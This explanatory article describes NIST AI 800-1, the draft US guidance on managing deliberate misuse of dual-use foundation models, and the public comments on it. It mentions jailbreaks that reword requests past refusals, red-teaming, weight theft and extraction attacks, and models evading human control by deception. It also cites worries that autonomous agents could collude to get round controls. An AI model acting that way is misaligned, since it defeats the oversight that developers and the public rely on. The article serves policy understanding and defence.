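# NIST AI 800-1: US guidance on managing misuse risk from dual-use foundation models

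## What is NIST AI 800-1 and why was it written?

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is a set of voluntary US guidelines for organizations that develop large, general-purpose AI models. It describes how developers can anticipate, measure and limit the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model, for example to develop a biological weapon, break into computer systems or generate sexual abuse imagery. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the document because an October 2023 executive order called for such guidelines. AISI published a first draft in July 2024 and a much longer second draft in January 2025.

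### The authors, the audience and the word "voluntary"

NIST is part of the US Commerce Department. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It runs laboratories, tests technologies such as fingerprint matching, and writes voluntary standards and guidance. Tabassi, the head of NIST's AI program, described it as a "non-regulatory agency" in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, testimony to Congress.

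The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after the executive order, to evaluate advanced AI and develop standards for testing it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the order at the White House, was the first director of the institute, which has since been renamed. In a public interview transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she described three kinds of work: testing models before release, writing guidance and doing the research that both depend on. NIST AI 800-1 was the institute's first guidance document, according to Hogan Lovells' *NIST and NTIA publish key resources on AI risk management and safety* (2024).

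The guidance is mainly for "initial developers," the drafts' term for organizations that train a model, as opposed to companies that build products on someone else's. The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), focuses on these developers because they do most to determine what a model can do, what protections it has and how other people get access to it. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), keeps that focus but adds short suggestions for others in the supply chain, including cloud companies, app stores and platforms that host models for download.

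None of these organizations has to comply. NIST cannot fine a developer, inspect it or stop a release, and no general AI regulator could do so instead. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law creating broad regulatory powers over AI. In the CSIS interview, Kelly presented this as a deliberate choice. She argued that the technology was changing too fast for anything but a nimble body, and that companies had their own reasons to cooperate, since a serious accident would set the whole industry back. The guidelines are also flexible. They set out seven objectives with suggested practices under each, and the first draft lets a developer substitute a different practice if it can explain why the substitute works at least as well.

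Voluntary guidance can still matter outside the agency that wrote it. For instance, litigants have cited NIST documents in product liability and false advertising cases. The executive order also linked this guidance more directly to a legal duty.

### The two presidential instructions

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines that would enable developers to carry out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully (Federal Register, 2023). The section also called for guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models." NIST published the first draft on July 26, 2024, the last day allowed.

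"Safety, security, and trustworthiness" in the order could include accidents, unreliable answers or discrimination, but AISI chose to write only about misuse. The order put red-teaming first, but in the guidance it is one of many recommended practices.

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Secretary to require companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to report certain information to the government, including each model's results in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1(a)(ii). A company could therefore have ignored NIST's advice on how to run its business and still have had to report how its model performed on tests that followed NIST's guidance. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to a note in the U.S. Code,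 a new order revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which ended the legal basis for the requirement.

Between the two drafts came a second instruction. On October 24, 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, which the 2023 order had itself required, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out. Section 3.3(e)(ii), printed in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, gave AISI 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to issue guidance on testing dual-use foundation models and managing their risks. It was more specific than the order had been. The guidance had to cover:

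- how to measure capabilities that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons or automate cyberattacks;
- how to address societal risks, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people;
- how to develop measures against malicious or improper use;
- how to test whether safety and security measures work;
- how to apply risk management from before development through to release.

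The memorandum also directed federal agencies that released models trained substantially on biological or chemical data to adopt the part of this guidance on biological and chemical safety, "as appropriate and feasible," once AISI had published it. Private developers remained free to decline. The second draft cites both the memorandum and the order, and its new appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse correspond closely to the first item on the list.

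### Which models count

Both drafts take their definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from section 3(k) of the order. In ordinary usage "dual-use" means that a thing has both beneficial and harmful applications, and Kelly explained the term that way. The legal definition in the Federal Register is narrower. It has five parts:

- The model learned from "broad data," a large and varied collection such as text from across the web, rather than a data set assembled for one task.
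- It "generally uses self-supervision." In this kind of training a model learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of its data, so that nobody has to label the examples by hand. The word "generally" makes this a typical feature more than a strict test.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
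- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, economic security, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order illustrates the last part with three examples. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." The order introduces these examples with "such as", so other dangerous capabilities can qualify too.

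A developer can check the first four parts from its own plans, but it has to test the model to check the fifth, which depends on what the model can do and how easily others could modify it. The developer of a large general model would therefore have to begin the risk assessment that the guidelines describe to find out whether they were meant for that model.

The size threshold is easy to apply but is a rough measure of danger. In the first draft's discussion of scale, AISI cautions that the number of parameters predicts performance with limited precision and has an uncertain relationship to any given risk. The threshold also leaves out small specialized models, some of which bear directly on the harms the guidelines address. Sexual abuse imagery is one of the main harms listed, yet AISI acknowledges in an endnote that "some generative image models" are among the smaller, domain-specific systems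 that people can misuse and that the document does not cover.

The definition has the same gap in biology. A design tool trained only on protein or DNA sequences may have far fewer parameters than a chatbot, and it also fails the "broad data" test. In its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) supported the second draft but asked AISI to do more to characterize the risks of specialized chemical and biological design tools. The order's reporting rule had set a computing threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than for other models. The definition that governs NIST AI 800-1 makes no similar allowance.

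Under the order's definition, a model still counts as a dual-use foundation model if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards meant to keep users from the dangerous capabilities. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents still counts if the underlying model has the knowledge. The order does not give a reason, but if safeguards exempted a model, a developer could avoid the guidelines by adding a filter, and nobody following the guidelines would then test whether the filter worked. Such tests matter because safeguards often fail. The second draft calls them "often underdeveloped and brittle" and notes that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply when an adversary rewords the request or adds text to it.

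### Weights, hosted models and open release

Much of the later argument about the guidelines concerns how a developer lets other people use a model. A trained model's parameters, also called its weights, are numbers that determine how the model responds to a given input. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and sufficiently powerful computers can run the model.

A developer can keep the weights private and offer a hosted model. Users send it requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another. The model runs on the developer's servers or those of a partner, such as a cloud company. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can watch for signs of misuse, block a request, close an account, or withdraw the model.

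Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight." Researchers can examine it directly, and businesses can adapt it and run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer cannot see how downloaded copies are used, add filters to them, or stop their owners from fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new data to change their behavior.

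Some developers take an intermediate approach, keeping the weights but letting customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API. The first draft treats these arrangements as different levels of access and says that each step toward wider access limits what the developer can do about misuse. Fine-tuning through an API can weaken protections against attempts to bypass the model's refusals, and sharing the weights limits the developer's ability to monitor misuse and respond to it.

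Publishing a model's weights is also very hard to reverse. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than expected from testing, the developer can return to an earlier version the same day. If a developer deletes published weights from its website, people who have already downloaded them can keep running, changing and sharing their copies. Both drafts warn that once weights are widely available, the options for rolling back a model or preventing its spread are "severely limited."

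This was not a federal policy against open release. In the same period, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, reported on open-weight models under the same executive order. It concluded that the evidence did not support restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks, according to a summary by Hogan Lovells. NIST AI 800-1 left the decision to publish with the developer. However, two of the measures it relied on, monitoring and withdrawal, work far better for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

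### What the guidelines cover

The second draft's glossary defines misuse risk as the risk "that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm," with risk measured by combining the probability of a harm with its magnitude. The guidance covers harms to public safety and national security. Both drafts name chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. In the drafts, the weapons are mostly a future danger, while the abusive images are already causing harm.

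The first draft also listed models that "aid deception and obfuscation," echoing the order's third example. The second draft's list omits this item. The order's example fit awkwardly in guidance on misuse, since a model can escape human oversight without a malicious user.

Neither draft covers accidents. The first also expressly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination, the tendency of a model to state falsehoods with confidence. For these risks, AISI referred developers to other NIST documents, chiefly the AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI. The companion covers 12 kinds of risk, and NIST published its final version on the same day as the first draft of AI 800-1.

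Commenters mostly accepted the limited scope, with reservations. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, agreed that one document could not cover every risk. CDT (2025) added that developers should not treat a risk's omission as a reason to neglect it.

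### The timeline of the drafts

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 1, 2023 | The administration announces AISI |
| July 26, 2024 | AISI publishes the first draft |
| September 9, 2024 | Comments on the first draft close |
| October 24, 2024 | Biden issues the national security memorandum |
| January 15, 2025 | AISI publishes the second draft |
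| March 15, 2025 | Comments on the second draft close |

NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* (2024) presented the first draft of the misuse guidelines as one of five products responding to the order. Three of the others were final versions of documents that had already been through public comment. NIST published a formal notice, *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), on August 8. The notice cited both the executive order and 15 U.S.C. 272, the statute that sets out NIST's general functions, as legal authority.

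The notice included five optional questions for the public. Four were about practical obstacles to meeting the objectives, the role of real-world monitoring, the protection of confidential information, and cooperation along the supply chain. The other was about how the guidance could better reflect differences in misuse risk between types of model and between ways of releasing them. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and AISI changed the treatment of open models, among other things, in response.

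## What did the drafts ask developers to do?

Both drafts give developers the same seven objectives in the same order: to work out how people might misuse a planned model, decide what protections it will need, guard it against intruders, test it, choose how to release it, watch for misuse afterwards, and report on all of this. When NIST announced the second draft, it listed five main changes, including new appendices and added material on open models and the supply chain. AISI had also reworded the requests themselves, in several cases leaving more to the developer's judgment, but the announcement did not list those changes.

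### Objectives, practices, recommendations and documentation

The guidance has four layers. An objective is an outcome to aim for, such as monitoring and responding to misuse. Each objective has practices that a developer can follow to reach it, such as responding to incidents. Each practice comes with recommendations on how to do it well, such as deciding in advance who is responsible for the response. The fourth layer is documentation, the records that could show whether and how the developer carried out the practice. For incident response, the documentation is a summary of the process and of who does what.

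The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft contains 20 practices, 94 recommendations and 36 suggested records. The first draft called its objectives "aspirational," and a footnote in the second says some of them may not be achievable given the state of the science.

| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk |
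| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
| 5 | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse |
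| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

Titus and Langevin (2024) praised the draft's documentation recommendations in *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization. They judged the recommendations more thorough than any comparable guidance because they would leave records for internal governance and outside audits.

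Other commenters asked who the records were for. The first draft described them as information a developer could share with the public or with selected parties. The second draft added "internal record-keeping" as a possible use. CDT asked AISI to give the reason for each record, since a document for outsiders needs a different format from one for internal records, and vague documents often help nobody. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted documentation to be public by default, after a check that publishing it would not be dangerous.

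The second draft also has a diagram that matches the objectives to stages of a model's life. The Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, objected in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) that these stages overlap and need not come in order, which makes it hard to assign a measure to the right moment. It preferred its own seven stages, which run from data collection to maintenance.

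### Objective 1: Identifying misuse before training

Under Practice 1.1 of the second draft, the developer starts before the model exists, forecasting its capabilities by studying a proxy model that is already in use and has similar capabilities. The developer gathers evidence on how often people misuse the proxy, how useful it is for harmful tasks and how well its safeguards work, then estimates how the new model will differ. If the forecast is uncertain and the outcome might be bad, the developer should consider testing more often during development and planning more protections. The developer also records which proxy it used and how it expects the new model to differ.

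Under Practice 1.2, the developer uses the forecast to draw up threat profiles. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model would help with each task, and the harm that would follow. One capability can need several profiles. For example, a criminal group and a nation state might have different uses for a model that finds software vulnerabilities automatically. The developer records the list of profiles, explains why it covers enough, and describes how it will be kept current.

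Under Practice 1.3, developers should estimate the likelihood and impact of each profile. They should account for tools attackers already have and obstacles the model cannot remove, such as limited access to physical materials.

The first draft asked developers to list the threats, assess their impact and then forecast the model's capabilities. In the second draft, the list of threats depends on the forecast, so a capability that nobody predicted could be missing from the profiles. As a partial remedy, the second draft suggests letting experts experiment freely with unfinished versions of the model.

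The drafts also differ on how a developer would learn from a bad forecast. The first draft asked developers to keep their early capability estimates alongside later measurements of the same model, so that a reader could see how far off the estimates were. The second draft asks them to compare past risk predictions with the actual impact of proxy models, "when and if relevant and accessible." This comparison is harder because the proxy may be another company's model and real-world impact is harder to observe than a test score.

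The first draft suggested consulting external experts on threat profiles and recording their input. The second draft mentioned experts but didn't say they should be external. CDT wanted AISI to recommend independent experts explicitly, since employees have a stake in the result. It also wanted the experts to include social scientists. A profile of someone who makes abusive images, for instance, depends on how such people behave and how the images spread, as well as on what the model can do.

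### Objective 2: From risk thresholds to a plan for mitigations

Practice 2.1 of the first draft asked each developer to "identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable." The developer would set and write down a threshold for each threat profile, weighing the model's benefits against the risk. It could choose any threshold, and the threshold didn't have to be a number. Even so, the developer could then have judged later test results against a standard it had set in advance.

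In the second draft, Practice 2.1 instead asks the developer to match expected capabilities to mitigations. For example, the appendix on chemical and biological misuse puts help with laboratory work in a class of capabilities that have important legitimate uses and serious potential for harm. For that class, it suggests that a developer might verify users' institutional affiliations and monitor users more closely. The developer would record how it decided which mitigations were proportionate and why it considers them adequate.

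Practice 2.2 calls for an organizational plan with resources, timelines, and concrete steps to take if testing shows that the mitigations fall short.

A list of mitigations is more useful to engineers than a threshold because it shows them what to build, but it does not define how much remaining risk is too much. The second draft still refers to an organization's "risk tolerances" in two places, but none of its practices includes setting them.

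Commenters who discussed thresholds mostly wanted them to be stricter. MIRI (2024) argued that developers should not set them alone. It said that independent experts and the public should at least be able to criticize them, and that ideally a qualified third party would set or approve them. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cited thresholds in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) as a sign that the first draft reflected recent safety research. After thresholds disappeared from the second draft, the group's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked AISI to recommend that companies decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it. Otherwise, a company that already has its results, and perhaps a launch date, may be tempted to set the limit just above those results.

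There were also arguments against thresholds. Titus and Langevin favored them but quoted OpenAI's remark that turning the results of a study on biological risk into a "meaningfully calibrated threshold" had proved difficult. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, said AISI should recognize the limits of current methods for measuring misuse risk and label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed.

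Some companies had already promised more than the second draft asks. Titus and Langevin pointed out that in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies pledged that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds defined in advance. The second draft suggests that developers consider aligning their transparency reports with those commitments, but it leaves out the thresholds that the commitments depend on.

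### Objective 3: Security against intruders and insiders

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The first draft called this risk "model theft," and the second calls it "unauthorized access." The meaning changed little, because the first draft's glossary already defined theft as unauthorized access to information that would substantially help someone recreate the model. The second draft adds a distinction between unauthorized access and unauthorized use, in which a legitimate customer breaks the terms of service or jailbreaks the model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards).

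The new title adds the words "if necessary," but the first draft's text had already limited the objective to cases where preventing theft was necessary to manage misuse risk. This condition matters most to developers who publish their weights, because anyone can download those weights without stealing them.

Practice 3.1 of the second draft asks developers to assess who might want to steal the model and how skilled they are, check their own compliance with standard cybersecurity guidance and, where relevant, hire testers to try to break in. Practice 3.2 asks for protections in proportion to the risk. Some are specific to AI, such as controls that stop anyone from moving very large files out of the company's systems, and defenses against extraction attacks, in which an outsider reconstructs part of a model by querying it. The draft suggests that developers record a summary of the evidence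 for Practice 3.1 and a summary of the security measures for Practice 3.2.

The level of protection needed depends on the threat profiles. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse says a developer may not need the highest level of security unless it expects sophisticated attackers with ample resources. The cyber appendix warns that people who want to use a model for hacking may also hack to get it, and tells developers to consider whether their security would stop such attackers, who may include nation states.

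Employees and contractors pose a separate problem because they already have access. The second draft recommends limiting who can reach the weights and suggests two-party control, in which no one can act alone. For models that pose severe risks, it says developers could also log employees' interactions with the model and require several people to be present when anyone uses it. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted AISI to treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. It worried that increasingly autonomous AI agents might drift beyond their intended tasks or work together to get around controls, though it called research on the subject underdeveloped.

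The first draft also asked developers, before building a more capable model, to combine their forecast of its dangerous capabilities with the probability of theft and compare the result with their risk tolerance. The second draft dropped this comparison but kept the most demanding recommendation that followed from it. If a model is safe only while it stays confidential, developers should build it only when the risk of intrusion is "sufficiently mitigated," and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

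### Objective 4: Testing capabilities and safeguards

Practice 4.1 asks the developer to test, before release, whether the model has the capabilities that the threat profiles identified as dangerous. Practice 4.2 asks it to use red teams to find out whether an attacker could get past the safeguards. The developer should describe each capability test in enough detail for others to reproduce it. For each red-team exercise, it should record the goal and the team's expertise, time, resources and access.

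The first draft was stricter about red teams. It told developers to rely on external experts who were "meaningfully independent" of the company. The second draft lists independence as one of several factors to consider when choosing the team, along with expertise and diversity of perspective. Under the first draft, a developer could conclude that an attacker was unlikely to succeed only after showing that a well-resourced red team had tried and failed. The second asks the developer to "evaluate whether" such a team can succeed, but leaves open what should follow if it does. The first draft also suggested documenting the results at each level of access and summarizing the strategies the team had tried, while the second suggests a "high-level summary" of the outcome.

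### Objective 5: Deciding whether and how to release

Once it has test results, the developer puts safeguards in place (Practice 5.1), estimates the risk that remains (5.2) and chooses how to release the model (5.3). The developer should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it.

An appendix to the second draft lists examples of safeguards. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to make it unlearn particular knowledge. It can add classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests and answers, and have people review what they flag. It can also restrict certain features to trusted users or release the model in stages. The cyber appendix suggests giving verified organizations early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, so they can repair their systems before attackers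 have the same tool. It also notes that this plan is weakened by the many organizations that are slow to install patches and by old systems that can no longer receive them.

If the remaining risk was too high, the first draft told the developer to decide whether the release should be "modified, delayed, or canceled." The second draft said "modified or delayed." The appendix on safeguards had a similar edit. If nothing else would protect a model from misuse, the first draft said it might be appropriate not to develop the model. The second draft referred instead to changing the development plan, including by delaying it, although the heading beside this text still read "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk."

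Titus and Langevin had asked for changes in the other direction. They found the first draft inconsistent about when a developer should halt work, and wanted "adjust or halt further development" to be the standard phrase. They also complained that AISI gave no clear criteria for when risk was "adequately managed," particularly during development. The second draft still uses "adequately" as its test without defining it.

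Both drafts suggest a margin of safety because, after a release, attackers may find new ways to get around the safeguards or combine the model with tools that make it more capable. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

The two drafts define this margin differently. Suppose a developer tolerates a 2% chance of some harm and wants a margin of one percentage point. In the first draft, the margin is the gap between estimated risk and the organization's tolerance, so the developer would release the model only if it estimated the risk at 1% or less. In the second draft, the margin is the gap between estimated risk and anticipated real-world risk, so if the developer estimated the risk at 1%, it would treat it as 2% to allow for error. It would then need a tolerance to compare that figure with, but setting one is no longer part of Objective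 2.

### Objective 6: Monitoring, incidents and reports from outside

Practice 6.1 asks the developer to monitor for misuse after release in every channel that gives people access to the model, and to ask partners who distribute the model to do the same. The second draft suggests scanning automatically first and having people review only what the scan flags, to save money and protect privacy. CDT supported monitoring but wanted firmer limits, since users may type highly sensitive information into a chatbot. It asked AISI to encourage techniques that show the developer only anonymized, aggregated prompts. At least one major developer had begun to use such techniques.

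Practice 6.2, on incident response, asks developers to assign responsibilities, plan for kinds of misuse that have not happened yet and, if the risk justifies it, hold drills. The second draft already asks developers to check their detection systems periodically, but the Institute for Security and Technology thought Objective 6 needed a further practice on whether these measures were working. Its proposed Practice 6.6 would have extended the checks to incident response, including what misuse went unnoticed and why particular measures failed.

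Practice 6.3 of the first draft covered employees and contractors who report problems inside the company. The second draft extends it to reports from the public. Under both drafts, developers should "protect and reward" people who report problems and address their concerns promptly. Neither draft specifies what that protection is. The Center for AI Policy asked for a specific commitment not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith.

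Outside researchers who try to defeat a model's safeguards, even to help fix them, may be breaking the developer's terms of service and could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Practice 6.4 therefore recommends a safe harbor, a published promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts. The promise covers researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw and when to tell the public. Both drafts also suggest giving vetted researchers access to versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

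This practice changed little between the drafts. Its main limitation is that the developer writes the disclosure policy, so a company could promise a safe harbor and still set conditions that few researchers would accept. The Federation of American Scientists favored guaranteeing safe harbors by law and, as Titus and Langevin noted, had published a proposal to do so.

Under Practice 6.5, the developer sets up a bounty program that rewards researchers who find flaws and report them under the disclosure policy. The second draft cites software companies' bug bounties as a model. Its definition of a flaw includes weaknesses in safeguards as well as ordinary security vulnerabilities, so a reliable new jailbreak could qualify.

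### Objective 7: Telling others

Practice 7.1 asks developers to publish transparency reports and update them regularly, for instance with each major version of a model. A report should describe the tests and their results, the safeguards, relevant facts about the training data, how the company makes its decisions, and what businesses that build on the model should do to prevent misuse. Developers can leave out details that would endanger the public or help people defeat the safeguards. The second draft adds the results of tests done after release and plans for future improvements.

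AISI changed the purpose of Practice 7.2, which covers the more detailed records, between the two drafts. In the first draft, developers would share these records "to promote accountability." The recipients had to be independent of the people developing and deploying the model and able to hold the developer to account, for example by disclosing deficiencies publicly. In the second draft, developers would share information with other developers, their customers and others in the supply chain, "as appropriate, to advance the science of AI safety."

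The new version may spread good methods faster, and it encourages companies to pool their threat profiles. But a customer or competitor that receives the records has no particular reason to look for failures, and may have agreed not to discuss them. The second draft still lists accountability as an aim of Objective 7, but no longer describes anyone who would hold developers accountable. The Center for AI Policy asked AISI to clarify which documents developers should share beyond their public reports.

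Under Practice 7.3, the developer reports confirmed cases of misuse to third parties such as public databases of AI incidents and, in the second draft, other developers. The developer decides which kinds of events to report. The practice's title covered "incidents and hazards" in the first draft but only "misuse incidents" in the second. The Center for AI Policy wanted the practice to include security incidents. As the practice stands, a developer whose model weights had been stolen could decide it had nothing to report until someone used them to cause harm.

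### Which requests could someone check?

Most of the practices combine something an outsider could verify with a decision that only the developer makes. The table gives examples from the second draft.

| Practice | What someone could check | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threat profiles (1.2) | Whether a list existed before training began | Which threats belong on it |
| Security (3.2) | Which measures and standards the developer cites | Whether they are "commensurate with risk" |
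| Red-teaming (4.2) | Who took part, with what time and access | Whether the team had adequate resources |
| Release (5.3) | Whether the developer recorded its reasons | Whether it managed the risk "adequately" |
| Safe harbor (6.4) | Whether a published policy rules out lawsuits and account restrictions | The disclosure rules researchers must follow |
| Bounties (6.5) | Whether the program exists and what its terms are | Which flaws earn a reward |
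| Transparency reports (7.1) | Whether a report appears for each major version | How much detail is safe to publish |

Anyone could check the last three online, because the policy, the terms and the report are useful only if the developer publishes them. Checking the others would require access to internal records. The second draft encourages developers to share such records, but a company could follow most of the guidance without doing so.

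The requests also become less specific as the stakes rise. The second draft specifies what a safe harbor policy should promise, but not how likely a serious attack would have to be before a developer should hold back a model.

### Roles for other companies, evaluators and government

The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, objected to the first draft's focus on initial developers. It wanted AISI to set out responsibilities along the whole chain of companies between a model and its users. In response, AISI added a two-page section to the second draft. CDT, which had made a similar argument, welcomed the addition.

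Compute providers, such as cloud companies, supply the machines on which developers train and run models. Their main role is to keep models secure. They can protect model weights in their data centers and agree with the developer on how much protection a given model needs.

Application developers and others who adapt or deploy a model may inherit its risks. They also make choices that the original developer cannot make for them, such as which safeguards to add and what the product is for. The second draft suggests that they start from the information the original developer shares and then manage the risks specific to their own product. App stores and similar platforms can monitor for and report misuse, and can write terms of service that discourage it.

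Third-party evaluators and auditors can test models and review the developer's records. According to the second draft, a community of such evaluators "helps maintain accountability for model developers." But they need the developer's cooperation, because the guidance doesn't entitle them to the model or the records. CDT asked AISI to recommend that developers make models available to independent evaluators before release. The role of academic researchers is to invent better safeguards and better ways to measure risk.

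Government agencies can study the most sensitive threats in classified settings, enforce the law against people who misuse models and help society prepare for attacks. They also have information that companies lack. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse proposes that developers assess what a model can do and agencies supply knowledge of who might use it as a weapon and how. Members of the public can report misuse to the police, to incident databases or to the companies involved.

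These suggestions are much looser than the ones for developers. The section points six of its eight groups to particular objectives, but not government agencies or the public. It mostly describes what each group "can" do and lists no records to keep. The Institute for Security and Technology also expected AI agents to make responsibility harder to assign. When several agents act on one another's outputs, the result may have little to do with what the company that deployed them intended.

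## How was a developer to judge how much risk a model adds?

Nearly every request in the guidance depends on an estimate of misuse risk. A developer needs one to choose mitigations and to decide how much security a model requires and how to release it. In the second draft, AISI limits the estimate to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces," which it calls marginal risk. A chatbot adds little risk by explaining something that anyone can find with a search engine, however dangerous the subject is.

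AISI had asked for much the same comparison in the first draft without using the term "marginal risk". In Practice 1.2, it told developers to estimate how much a model would help someone cause harm on a larger scale, at lower cost or more effectively than they could with the tools they already had. When NIST announced the second draft, it listed the emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes.

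### Where the idea comes from

Both drafts cite *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Kapoor and colleagues ask how much additional risk society faces because developers publish model weights. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, had already called this the critical question and described the evidence on it as "quite limited." The 2024 paper proposes six steps for answering it, adapted from threat modeling in computer security:

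1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse a model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defenses exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond what those defenses can handle.
5. Consider how easily society could improve its defenses in response.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

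Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two cases. One was the use of models to find software vulnerabilities automatically. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had free tools for this, the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had succeeded in doing it maliciously with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. They made this judgment in early 2024, and they assumed that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved.

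The researchers found considerable marginal risk in the other case, nonconsensual sexual imagery of real people. People had long been able to make such images with photo editing software, but open image models let people with little skill make them of a particular person on a laptop or phone. Nobody could recall the models, and it was unclear how well new laws would work when the images spread through anonymous or encrypted channels.

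They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. A study could be accurate and still fail to show that open models had added any risk. In a summary for the research institute Stanford HAI, they called one MIT study a cautionary tale about leaving out comparisons with closed models and with existing technology such as web search.

AISI applied the idea to all dual-use foundation models, whether hosted or open. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that their framework could not settle a release decision by itself, because it does not weigh added risk against the benefits of release or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

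### What to compare a model with

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds over a baseline, so the answer depends on which baseline the developer chooses. Suppose the chance of a particular attack in a given year is 1% when attackers have only a search engine, 3% when they also have the best open-weight model already available, and 3.5% once a new model comes out. The new model adds 2.5 percentage points compared with the search engine alone, but only 0.5 points compared with what attackers could already do using the older model.

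AISI used different baselines in different parts of its guidance. Practice 1.3 of the second draft tells developers to count "existing models or other digital tools" among the alternatives, which would give the smaller figure in this example. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse mentions comparisons with the internet, specialist software and human experts. The cyber appendix starts from the harm that attacks cause now, including any harm from attackers' existing use of AI.

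OpenAI used several baselines when it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested a version that they had made as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. On the company's own tests, this version was weaker overall than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. The modified gpt-oss was about level with the best existing open-weight models on most biological tests and clearly ahead on one. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

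Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability beyond that of models anyone could already download. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. If no comparable open-weight models had existed, the same test scores would have implied a larger added risk. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's added capability slightly, because the team had not given the other open-weight models the same extra training and so probably underestimated what they could do.

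There is a good argument for a baseline that includes models people can already download, since holding back a new model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is available. But the baseline rises whenever a developer publishes a more capable model. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months. If ten successive releases each add half a percentage point to the chance of an attack, the chance rises by five points, even though each developer can truthfully report adding only half a point.

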